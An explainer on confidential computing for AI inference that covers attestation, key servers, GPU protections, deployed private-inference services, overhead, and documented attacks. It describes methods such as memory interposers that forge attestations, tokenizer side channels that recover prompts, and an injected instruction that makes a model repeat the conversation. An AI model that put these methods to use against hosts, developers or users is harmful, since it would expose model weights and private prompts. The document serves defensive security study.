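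Every machine that loads the model has to go through these steps, so a developer with 1,000 servers should see 1,000 key releases in the key server's log, and an extra one is a reason to investigate. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

The developer also has to keep the list of approved programs short. If version 1 of the inference program has a flaw that leaks memory, and it stays on the list after version 2 fixes the flaw, the host can start version 1 on a genuine TEE, let it receive the key, and use the flaw to get the weights out. Encrypted weights are also worth stealing, because a thief can keep them for years in case the key leaks.

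### How a prompt reaches the model

Before sending a prompt, the user's own software asks the service for an attestation, checks the signature, and compares the measurement with those of published versions of the program. It then encrypts the prompt with a public key from the attestation. Routers and load balancers can forward the encrypted prompt but can't read it. The program in the TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model, and encrypts the answer before sending it back.

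Cohere generates the encryption keys for its service inside the TEE and never receives a copy. Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, compares the hardware's evidence with the expected measurements. The customer's software checks Intel's result before sending anything.

Few users could judge a measurement themselves, but Miller explains how others can do it for them. The provider publishes its source code and the measurements of the finished programs, and public logs keep copies of past attestations. An auditor can use these to check what ran on a particular day. If the user's software accepts only programs in the public log, a host would have to publish any special version meant for one company where auditors could find it. Attestation covers every connection, whereas random replays are bad at catching such targeted tampering.

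The user's software must also be trustworthy. If the company that runs the service also supplies the app or web page, it could distribute a version that skips the check. A web page is less secure than an app because the company can send different code to different visitors.

Some designs decrypt the prompt before it reaches the TEE. In the system Anthropic outlined in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, an API server decrypts each prompt, turns it into tokens and encrypts it again for the machines that run Claude. Anthropic calls this server's security equally important but describes only the machines behind it. If the API server ran on a rented machine without a TEE of its own, the host could read the prompts there.

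Even when messages stay encrypted until they reach the TEE, the host can see the time and size of each one and, in Cohere's service, which model the customer called.

### Extending protection to the accelerator

A TEE on the main processor is not enough, because the accelerators do most of the computation and need the weights and the prompt data. Nvidia's H100, part of its Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) examines how that mode works.

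The H100 relies on a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. When the GPU starts, it checks that Nvidia signed its firmware. It can then produce its own attestation, based on a key burned into the chip at the factory. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on encryption keys. The virtual machine then encrypts the model's weights and puts them in shared memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts them. The host can read the shared memory and record traffic on the PCIe link, but it gets only encrypted data. The GPU also blocks most of the controls the host normally has, and it erases its memory before another customer can use the GPU.

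While it works, the H100 GPU protects its memory with a firewall instead of encrypting it. The firewall blocks outside access to a protected region, which can cover about 90% of the memory. The memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, and their security depends on the assumption that opening the package to probe the connections is highly impractical. That assumption is less safe when the host owns thousands of these GPUs and can take some apart to practice.

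Outsiders can check only part of this design. The kernel driver is the only open-source component, so Gu and colleagues had to work out the rest from experiments, patents and Nvidia's presentations. Those sources conflicted about which of two small processors inside the GPU produces the attestation. This shows how little Nvidia had published, but it doesn't point to a weakness, because both processors are inside the protected area.

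When Gu and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had disabled confidential mode for groups of Hopper GPUs working together, which ruled it out for the largest models. If 90% of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory is protected, each GPU has room for 72 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 14 GPUs. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt the links between GPUs. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that the generation after that, Vera Rubin, would extend the protection to a full rack.

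The alternative is to attach an ordinary accelerator to a protected virtual machine. The hardware or hypervisor then allows only that virtual machine to use the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not fully secure, because data crosses the link to the accelerator unencrypted. A host with recording equipment on the link could capture the model's weights as they load.

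Anthropic chose a version of this approach because not all accelerators fully support confidential computing. A small program called a loader runs on its own virtual machine and is the only software that handles decrypted weights. The rest of the inference software treats the loader as an accelerator. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed them. An intruder who took over the rest of the inference software would still not get the weights.

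The design does not shut out the host, however. Anthropic wrote that methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator weren't yet well established, and that in the meantime it would rely on its hosts for physical and hypervisor security. The design's attestations come from a trusted platform module (TPM), which records measurements as a machine starts. In rented virtual machines, the host usually provides the TPM as software, so a dishonest host could make it report false measurements.

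### Who controls the key, the program and the chip?

Genuine TEEs may not keep the host out if the host also runs the key server. The host's own key server is the easiest to set up because it often supports the host's TEEs already. But the host has physical and network access to that server, so it could bypass the developer's policy and decrypt the weights.

A developer that runs the key server on its own machines avoids this, but has to protect those machines and write software that checks attestations correctly. A mistake in that software could send the key to a fake TEE. The developer can also run the key server inside a TEE, so that the key never exists outside one. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key server may have to stay on to avoid losing the key.

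Whoever builds the inference program could hide code in it. A host could use this to leak weights, and a developer could use it to leak prompts. Publishing the source code doesn't prove that the finished program matches it. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file, so the host, the developer and an outside auditor can each build the program and compare its measurement with the one in the attestation. Making a build reproducible takes careful engineering, because even a different date stored in the file changes the measurement. If a build isn't reproducible, specialists can analyze the finished program and compare it with the source code, but this is slower and less certain.

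Sharing the source code only between the host and the developer would protect the weights from the host, but users would still have to trust both companies with their prompts.

The last choice is whose chip signs the attestation. If Intel, AMD or Nvidia made the chip, a host could fake an attestation only by getting that company's help, finding a flaw, or extracting a key from the hardware. Even then, the host may supply some of the trusted software. Cohere notes that some firmware and virtual devices from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform are closed source. Attestation can show that these components are genuine and which version is running, but customers can't inspect them.

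### When the host makes the chip

Amazon and Google design their own accelerators, Trainium and the TPU, and Anthropic uses both. Amazon also designs the Nitro hardware that separates its customers' virtual machines, and its own certificate authority certifies the attestations of its Nitro Enclaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the host must guarantee that nobody has stolen the root of trust's private key and that the hardware measures code correctly. When Amazon is the host and also made the hardware, a developer that wants protection from Amazon must rely on Amazon's own guarantee.

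Attestation still helps against most of the people who might misuse the host's access. A technician or a support engineer can't forge Amazon's signature, and neither can an intruder who has taken over one server. But Amazon's leadership could order new firmware that reports the approved measurement whatever code is running. To do the same on a machine with AMD and Nvidia chips, they would need those companies' help or a successful attack on the hardware.

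In 2024, AWS said it planned to offer encryption for AI data travelling from the customer to the accelerator, on both its Trainium2 chips and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. This would help against eavesdroppers, but with Trainium2, AWS would still make the chip, run the data center and sell a competing model.

A developer could limit its most valuable models to machines whose chips the host did not design, but it would give up a large part of Amazon's and Google's capacity during a shortage. SpaceX's Colossus 1 meets this condition because it uses Nvidia GPUs, though whether Anthropic uses their confidential mode is not public. Anthropic has urged chip designers to build a root of trust into their accelerators. This would let Anthropic trust less of the surrounding system, but it would not help when the host also designed the chip.

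### Systems already in use

Apple, Google and Meta all run private inference for consumers. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple built the servers around its own chips and left out the remote login tools that administrators normally use. It publishes the server software in a public log, and a phone sends requests only to servers whose software is in that log. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, which makes it harder to direct a particular person's requests to a compromised server. Apple also inspects the servers' parts before use in front of an outside observer.

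Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 for some features on its Pixel phones. It runs Gemini models on TPUs and uses TEEs on AMD processors. The security company NCC Group reviewed it, but *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, describes Google's assurances as difficult to verify because Google publishes neither the source code nor the finished program. Apple's users have a better chance of catching a change, since researchers can examine the software that Apple publishes.

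Meta's Private Processing, announced in 2025, runs AI features such as message summaries for WhatsApp. It uses AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, so neither Meta nor WhatsApp is the root of trust. Another company relays the requests, and an outside company keeps a record of the approved software.

| System | What it protects | From whom | Who made the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Prompts and answers | Apple's staff and intruders | Apple |
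| Google Private AI Compute | Prompts and answers | Google's staff and intruders | Google and AMD |
| Meta Private Processing | WhatsApp messages and the AI's answers | Meta's and WhatsApp's staff and intruders | AMD and Nvidia |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Prompts and answers | Cohere, the cloud host and intruders | Intel or AMD, and Nvidia |

All four companies promise to protect prompts, but none makes a comparable promise about weights. Apple, Google and Meta run these services themselves, so they have little reason to hide the weights from the host. Their systems show that private inference can work for consumer products, but they don't test whether it can keep weights secret from a rival that owns the machines, as Anthropic and OpenAI would need. Cohere's service comes closest because its weights are also inside the TEE while the model runs, but they would be safe from the cloud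 host only if Cohere also kept them encrypted in storage and controlled the key.

The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that private AI services offer weaker guarantees than end-to-end encrypted messaging. Only the sender's and recipient's devices need to decrypt an encrypted message, but a private AI service has to decrypt the user's prompt on a server. Its users therefore also depend on the chip maker, the companies that run the relays, and any system that checks prompts for abuse.

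Smaller companies, including Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, sell private inference for open models. Miller estimates that such providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day, so most of OpenRouter's customers still rely on providers' promises of privacy.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans

OpenAI has moved from proposals to a small trial. Its earlier post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, called for GPUs with their own cryptographic identities, so that developers could encrypt weights for particular chips and users could encrypt prompts for the chips serving them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced Private Intelligence, a privacy program for businesses. On November 25 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a small group of customers had begun testing one part of the program, Private Inference.

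Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI's private inference service processes prompts and answers in attested trusted execution environments that the company's own engineers should not be able to read. OpenAI is adding capacity for a wider launch but hasn't set a date, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that it had not published a price. A job advertisement for OpenAI's Private Computing team mentions ChatGPT, the developer interface and future consumer devices, so the company seems to have plans beyond business customers.

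The second part of the program, Private Safety Processing, covers abuse monitoring, which is why some developers and hosts keep prompts to their top models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems will look for patterns in text stored on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's systems under a key the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a problem. Its staff can't read the text, even when the system flags it, unless the customer chooses to share it, for example to appeal a decision. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for human review as the law requires.

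In its announcements, OpenAI has described both parts only as protection for customers' data. Private Inference could also help protect OpenAI's model weights from hosts if OpenAI encrypts the weights and controls their release.

Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference but has not released a product. It said in the paper that the work was at an early stage and that it was too soon to predict what features might follow. *OpenPcc* noted in June 2026 that Anthropic's paper gave only a high-level overview, without an implementation that others could use.

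In September, Anthropic announced a different kind of protection for business customers, called EFS. According to 凤凰网, customers keep their data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and automatic monitoring sends warnings directly to them, so Anthropic's staff do not need to read anything. Anthropic planned to make EFS generally available later in the fall. It doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud host for storage and traffic.

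Confidential computing protects prompts during processing, while EFS controls the stored copies. EFS also moves some trust from Anthropic to the host. For example, if a customer keeps both the data and the key in Amazon's cloud, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text, but Amazon has the encrypted files and runs the key server.

### How much speed does protection cost?

Encryption and extra checks slow a model down, but not by much in the tests so far. Chrapek and colleagues ran the open model Llama 2 on servers with Intel Xeon processors and on Nvidia H100 GPUs, with and without TEEs:

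| Protection | Model | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, one processor | Llama 2 7B | 4.8–6.2% |
| Intel TDX, one processor | Llama 2 7B | 5.5–10.7% |
| Intel TDX, two processors | Llama 2 | 12.1–23.8% |
| H100 confidential mode | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |

The single-processor figures for TDX include the overhead of running in a virtual machine. Compared with an ordinary virtual machine, which many cloud customers already use, TDX added only 3% to 7%. The overhead for five other small models, with 6 to 8 billion weights, was between 3.1% and 13.1%.

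The loss on the H100 shrank as the team processed more requests together or used longer prompts. Some of the added work, such as encrypting commands to the GPU, takes about the same time however much the GPU has to calculate. An extra millisecond makes a 15-millisecond step 7% longer but a 100-millisecond step only 1% longer. Busy commercial services handle many requests together, so they might lose less than the team did in these tests.

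The results with two processors suggest the opposite for very large models. The processors had to encrypt everything they sent each other, and the TEE software handled memory badly when it was divided between them. Llama 2 70B, which was too large for one processor's memory, took more than 200 milliseconds per token under TDX, slower than the team's estimate of human reading speed. A frontier model runs on many accelerators that constantly exchange data, so results from a model with 7 billion weights aren't enough to tell how much it would slow down. Newer GPUs that encrypt their links in hardware may do much better.

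At full delivery, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, so losing even 6% of the capacity would waste about $186 million a month. During a chip shortage, Anthropic might not be able to replace that capacity at any reasonable price. Chrapek and colleagues found that protected Intel processors could sometimes be cheaper than confidential H100s, but those processors are little help for a model that needs racks of accelerators.

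### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for deciding which machines may decrypt a model. It is meant for developers whose customers want to run a model on infrastructure they control, such as a national cloud (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). A contract can limit what such a customer does with the weights, but the developer has no technical way to enforce it once the weights leave its servers. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said the standard "protects the model from the customer". It could protect a model from a cloud host in the same way.

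The developer signs a set of conditions a machine must meet. To load the model, a machine requests a single-use random number from a key server, known in the standard as a key broker. The processor (and the GPU, if the conditions require it) then signs a statement that ties this number to the running program and to a key for receiving the reply. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, the statement is recent, and the certificates have not been revoked. If these checks pass and the statement matches the developer's conditions, the broker encrypts the key to the weights so that only that program can decrypt it.

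The developer can later withdraw permission, which prevents a machine from getting the key again but doesn't by itself remove weights that a running machine has already decrypted. To remove those, the approved program would have to check its permission regularly and erase the weights when the permission expires.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also built the software twice independently and got identical results across 5,948 files, which is the test for a reproducible build.

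The public demonstration shows much less, because it runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder instead of a real key. The release also includes 91 automated checks, which test the software's logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing all 91 shows a developer that the software follows the standard, but the developer still has to test the machines they plan to use.

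The standard's most serious limit would remain on real hardware. The broker recognizes an approved chip by its signature, so an attacker who has extracted the chip's private key can sign a false statement and receive the key to the weights. OPAQUE acknowledges that researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and it does not claim to have solved the problem.

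## How has confidential computing failed?

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the confidential computing built into current Intel and AMD servers, in one case with $159 of parts. They did this in laboratories, and there appears to be no public case of a host using such an attack on a customer. The failures that exposed customers in 2026 came from mistakes companies made in setting up their services. The laboratory attacks matter most to a developer that wants protection from the host itself, because the host already has the access these attacks require.

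### Two weaknesses in encrypted memory

A processor with a TEE encrypts data in small blocks on the way to memory. The encrypted block *C* depends on only three things:

*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *d*)

Here *K* is the secret key, *a* is the address in memory, and *d* is the data. The same data at the same address therefore always gives the same encrypted block. Someone who records the traffic between the processor and the memory can't decrypt a block, but can recognize it when it appears again. If a block only ever holds "yes" or "no", and the observer knows which it held at one point, they can read every later answer.

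Secret keys can leak this way too. Signing software often uses a small table of precomputed numbers, and each piece of the secret key determines which entry the software reads next. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) matched the encrypted entries they saw against a dictionary of the table's contents and recovered an Intel attestation key while the machine signed a single statement. For example, if each lookup depends on four bits of a 256-bit key, the table has 16 entries, and 64 recognized lookups give the whole key.

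The other weakness is that the processor can't check whether memory holds the latest value, a guarantee engineers call freshness. For example, if a program changes a setting from "copying allowed" to "copying forbidden" but the new value never reaches memory, the processor later reads the old one, which still decrypts correctly.

Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers avoided both weaknesses, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up the stronger encryption to reach one terabyte on servers. A large AI model needs that much memory, but the overhead of checking freshness grows with memory because the processor has to keep and protect a version number for every block.

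### Four attacks with an interposer

An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket, where it can record or alter everything that passes. Four recent attacks on server TEEs have used one:

| Attack | Year | Memory | Cost of parts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key from Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Under $50 | Read and changed SGX memory, and falsified attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
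| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted a key that can sign false attestations for SGX and TDX |
| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Read protected TDX memory and forged a TDX measurement |

WireTap and TEE.fail only record memory traffic and exploit repetition in its encryption. WireTap slowed the traffic enough for second-hand equipment to record it and obtained a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Battering RAM tampers with memory instead. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same memory cells after the machine has finished its startup checks, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment. An attacker can then replace the data the processor expects with old or misplaced encrypted data. The Hacker News (2025) reported that this works only with DDR4, an older type of memory.

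TEE.fail brought the listening attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. The machine they attacked had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a customer who insisted on the latest security updates would have accepted it. The team also took signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it does not hide the traffic from someone physically connected to the memory.

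DDRop exploits the missing freshness check on DDR5. Its interposer makes the memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it, so the old contents stay in place. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report in *DDRop* that the interposer runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. After one visit to the server, they could carry out the rest of the attack in software. The $159 covers the parts for one interposer in a batch of ten, but not labor or research.

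On Intel TDX, they discarded the writes that were supposed to clear a new page table. The table kept entries the attackers had prepared, which gave their own virtual machine access to memory anywhere in the server. How much they could do with it depended on TDX's integrity mode:

| What the attackers did | Default mode (logical integrity) | Optional mode (cryptographic integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| Read another customer's protected memory | Yes | Not shown |
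| Switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode | Yes, with a 50% chance per attempt | Not shown |
| Forge the measurement of their own virtual machine | Yes | Yes |

In debug mode, the hypervisor can request a readable copy of a virtual machine's memory. The attackers took the copy and restored the original settings, and the victim's attestation looked the same as before. The optional mode detects changes made under a different virtual machine's key, so it protects other customers but does not stop attackers from changing their own machine's records.

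### Why a forged attestation does the most damage

Reading memory through an interposer is an awkward way to steal a large model. Intel requires a server to have at least eight memory modules with 16 channels to use TDX, and the equipment in TEE.fail could monitor only one channel at a time. The weights pass through main memory while the model loads, but then stay mostly in the accelerators' memory, which none of these interposers reaches.

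Forging an attestation avoids that work. The key server that guards the weights checks a signature and a measurement, but it can't inspect the machine. An attacker with an extracted attestation key can write a statement that names the approved program, add their own public key, and sign it. The statement passes every check, so the key server sends the decryption key for the weights to an ordinary, unprotected computer. If the attacker is the host, they already have the encrypted weights.

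The chip that supplied the attestation key doesn't have to be in the server that runs the model. Chuang and colleagues write that they could use their leaked key to sign false statements for any processor. An attacker could buy a second-hand server, extract its key at home and use it to sign attestations for a machine somewhere else, as long as that machine could reach the key server. DDRop is more limited in this respect because it forges a measurement on the server that holds the interposer, and that server's genuine hardware then signs the false result.

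Chuang and colleagues tried this on AI software, targeting dstack, Phala's toolkit for running programs in TEEs. They ran two applications, one of them an interface to a language model, on a GPU without any protection. Both passed Nvidia's attestation because the team presented a genuine Nvidia statement from a different computer as their own. They did not need to extract a key from the GPU, because dstack relied on the Intel processor's signed statements to verify the machine, and they could forge those statements.

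A forged attestation also deceives users, because an app that checks it before sending a prompt would encrypt the prompt for the attacker's machine. The developer could notice only from the key server's log, which records every key release. But a host could keep the number of releases looking normal by shutting down a real server, reporting a routine restart and having the false machine request the key in its place.

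### Attacks that need only software

*Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can defeat AMD's SEV-SNP with software alone, so a host may not have to open a server to attack it. When an AMD server starts, a small security processor sets up a table that records which virtual machine owns which memory. The hypervisor redirects the security processor's traffic to a device that the attacker controls, and the startup checks succeed even though the server never sets up some critical protections. The hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or produce valid attestations.

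Two other attacks on AMD exploit the processor itself. *SKYFALL* recovers data that a protected virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. *StackWarp* works when the host runs its own code on the same processor core as the victim. It recovered a private key and bypassed a password check, even on fully patched AMD Zen 5 processors.

Chip makers can often correct flaws like these with an update. Because an attestation includes the firmware version, a key server or an app can then refuse machines that lack the update. WhatsApp's app enforces minimum versions this way, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). But updates don't fix the weakness in memory encryption that interposers exploit. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that new microcode, the updatable instructions inside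 a chip, could not change that part of its current processors.

### Reading a prompt from the memory it touches

In May 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego, Google and the German research center CISPA presented an attack that recovers prompts without decrypting anything. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a side-channel attack, which uses information that leaks through the way a program runs. The researchers observed the tokenizer, the software that splits a prompt into tokens.

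A tokenizer looks up pieces of text in a large table, and each entry stays at a fixed place in memory until the program restarts. Memory encryption hides what an entry contains, but the host still manages the memory and shares the processor's cache with the protected virtual machine. The host can briefly block a region of memory to detect when the virtual machine tries to use it, and can time its own access to the cache to narrow the location down to 64 bytes. The order in which the tokenizer looks up the entries reveals the order of the words.

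The host first has to learn which entry is where. It does so by sending about 4,000 prompts of its own and watching what they touch, which took the team roughly six hours. After that, it needs to observe each user's prompt only once. The team tested this on 500 questions and then on 500 invented personal profiles, with two small open models:

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between the recovered question and the original | 91.5% | 94.2% |
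| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Profiles that gave up complete credit card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles that gave up a Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The similarity score counts the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. For the questions, the team used another language model to remove repeated fragments from the raw result. Splitting a question into tokens while being observed took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

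The conditions favored the attacker. The virtual machine had a single processor core, ran one well-known open-source program, and handled prompts one at a time. A commercial service that splits many prompts into tokens at once would probably produce a more confusing record. Using a larger model would not prevent the attack, because a model's size doesn't affect its tokenizer. Neither would running the model on a protected GPU, since the tokenizer usually runs on the main processor. The attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights, so a developer could defeat the attack in its present form by keeping the whole vocabulary secret, though Hornetz and colleagues consider this rare.

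TDXRay reveals prompts but not weights. In Anthropic's published design, the server that turns prompts into tokens is separate from the machines that run Claude, so an attacker would have to watch that server. Hornetz and colleagues warned Intel, Anthropic, OpenAI, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in November 2025.

The remedy is a table that the program reads in a pattern unrelated to the prompt. In the team's measurements, such a table was 52 to 369 times slower than a normal one, but a lookup still took only microseconds. At five microseconds per token, a 10,000-token prompt would take an extra twentieth of a second. *OTRO* (2026) proposes a tokenizer built on this idea. *TDXRay* (2026) reports replies from Intel, which says software inside the TEE can prevent such attacks by following its guidance, and from AMD, which calls the techniques known behavior outside what SEV-SNP promises.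 Both replies leave the defense to the developers of the inference software, and a user can't easily tell whether they have added it.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

An attestation proves that a genuine TEE is running approved code somewhere. A user also has to know that this TEE is at the other end of the encrypted connection. Many services try to establish both at once by exchanging the attestation while setting up the connection.

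*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analyzed seven ways of tying a server's attestation to an encrypted connection. It used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks, and found that all seven let an attacker divert the connection, so that the user's software checks a genuine server's attestation but then encrypts the prompt for a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported in July 2026 that the affected systems included Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems, and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

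The attacker first has to extract a short-lived private key from a genuine TEE, according to Vulners' summary of the official entry for CVE-2026-33697. The flaw's severity therefore depends on how hard that key is to get. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defense, assumes that stealing the key requires a physical attack, in which case a connection to a well-guarded building would be safe. Sardar and colleagues maintain that the method fails even when the attacker has no physical access. StackWarp partly supports their view, because it extracted a private key from a protected virtual machine using only software, although an attacker has less time to steal a short-lived key.

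The people responsible for several of these systems accepted the finding. In July 2026, an industry project archived its implementation, a proposed internet standard was withdrawn by its writers, and Edgeless Systems published a warning rating the flaw as high severity.

An older mistake in WhatsApp's system would have made a similar theft more useful to an attacker. Before the security company Trail of Bits audited the system, its attestations contained neither a timestamp nor a random number from the user's app. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its attestation and connection keys and used them indefinitely. Sardar and colleagues list WhatsApp's system as one that ties the attestation to a random number from the app. This makes an old attestation useless, but in their analysis it does not prevent a diversion while the user is connecting.

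They recommend requesting the attestation after the two sides have connected, and including a secret that only those two sides share. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, a system that ties attestation to the current connection without changing existing applications. Its creators tested it on a protected virtual machine with a processor from the Chinese company Hygon.

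### Mistakes at Phala, NEAR AI and Venice

The failures that reached paying customers involved no attack on the hardware. At Phala, the TEE should have kept the intruder away from the prompts, but the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. Miller adds that the intruder got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases of Phala's live traffic passing through software in that mode.

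Attestation can expose such a setting, but only if someone checks it. Most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, 40 to 75 billion tokens a day until November 11. OpenRouter's users had no direct connection to a TEE whose attestation they could verify, so they relied on OpenRouter to check or on Phala to have set up its servers correctly.

NEAR AI's TEE was on and running approved code, but the code had a flaw. Its inference program, SGLang, has a control route for loading new weights, and anyone who can reach it can make SGLang run commands. Operators are supposed to protect the route with a password, but NEAR AI never set one, so only a proxy, which filters incoming requests, kept outsiders away. Between November 6 and 8, an intruder used a second flaw to get a request past the proxy and run code inside the TEE. Attestation could not have revealed the problem beforehand, because the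 measurement matched the published software.

A small company called teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had come close to preventing the break-in. In its public reviews, it pointed out the missing password in August and noted in September that the proxy was the only barrier. It missed the flaw in the proxy and didn't notice that one of the routes could run code.

Venice, a reseller of private inference, left the key used to encrypt answers open to substitution. A user's software encrypts the prompt for the TEE and also sends a public key, which the TEE uses to encrypt its answer. The public key travels in the unencrypted part of the message, which Venice's server rewrites in every request. An employee or an intruder could substitute their own key and read the answer. The researcher known as KTibow, who reported the flaw, added that the attacker could also insert an instruction to repeat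 the whole conversation, which would reveal the prompt. Miller describes this attack as possible and reports no theft by this method. Moving the public key inside the encrypted part would prevent the substitution.

Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw. Apart from a 2025 audit of dstack, Miller found no professional audits of the software behind these services, and no program that paid outsiders for reporting flaws in it. Publishing source code gives experts a chance to find mistakes, but these companies had few people whose job was to look for them.

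### Attacks that chip makers don't promise to stop

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the interposers work. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing its own 2021 document, which said that against an attacker with physical access, its memory encryption gives limited secrecy and no protection against altered or outdated data. Intel did not register the attacks as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that position for DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no countermeasures because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

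Official severity scores can mislead customers. Sardar and colleagues compare several flaws in confidential computing on the usual 0-to-10 scale. The flaw they found scores 7.5, and Fabricked, a software attack on AMD, scores 5.9. TEE.fail, which lets an attacker forge attestations for any Intel server of the affected kind, has no score.

The chip makers' position is reasonable if the customer trusts the data center and fears only hackers or other customers. But many buyers want more from confidential computing. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEEs separate the company that runs a chip from the one that secures it. A developer that buys the technology for this reason is relying on protection against someone who can open the server, which the chip makers do not offer.

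Guarded buildings make the attacks harder. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, lists armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at a Google data center. It says the TEE.fail attack costs $1,000 and takes 15 minutes, and argues that only such security keeps someone with the equipment from getting the keys. A stranger would probably fail to get in. A technician already works inside, but would also need control of the server's software. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives this as a condition for DDRop.

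The host's executives could provide both, and the guards work for them. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that someone could plant an interposer before the server reaches the data center, or that law enforcement could force the host to give access. An attack would still leave people who knew about it and perhaps a circuit board that someone could find. This risk of discovery deters a host more than if it could copy memory with a command.

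### What the proposed fixes would change

| Proposed fix | What it would stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Memory encryption that never repeats, with a freshness check | The interposer attacks described here | Flaws in software, and all the servers already in use |
| Intel's cryptographic integrity mode | Battering RAM's method, and DDRop's attacks on other customers | DDRop's forged measurement, and TEE.fail |
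| Proof of which company owns the machine | False attestations from machines elsewhere | Attacks by that company |
| A list of individual approved chips | Attestation keys taken from any other chip | A physical attack on a listed chip |

Better memory encryption would address the cause, but it needs new processors. Chuang and colleagues say making it work for large amounts of memory will take more research, and they expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

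Proof of ownership is closer to practical use. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organization confirm that an attested machine belongs to it. *Mind the Gap*, a post from the blockchain research group Flashbots, describes a protocol that combines a root of trust from the chip maker with one from the data center's operator, and mentions a similar Intel plan, Platform Ownership Endorsement. These systems suit blockchain networks, in which anyone can connect a server from home. If such a network accepts only machines in Google's or Amazon's buildings, an extracted key is much less useful to a hobbyist.

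Ownership checks are circular for a developer that distrusts its host, because they show that the machine belongs to the company, such as Amazon, that the developer wants protection from. They would still help against an intruder who tried to use a stolen key in another country.

A list of approved chips gives the developer more control. The developer's key server could record each processor's identity at installation, with the developer's inspectors present, and refuse all other processors. The host would then have to attack one of the listed machines, which the inspectors might have sealed. Doing this for thousands of machines takes a lot of work, and every replacement part would require another visit from the inspectors.

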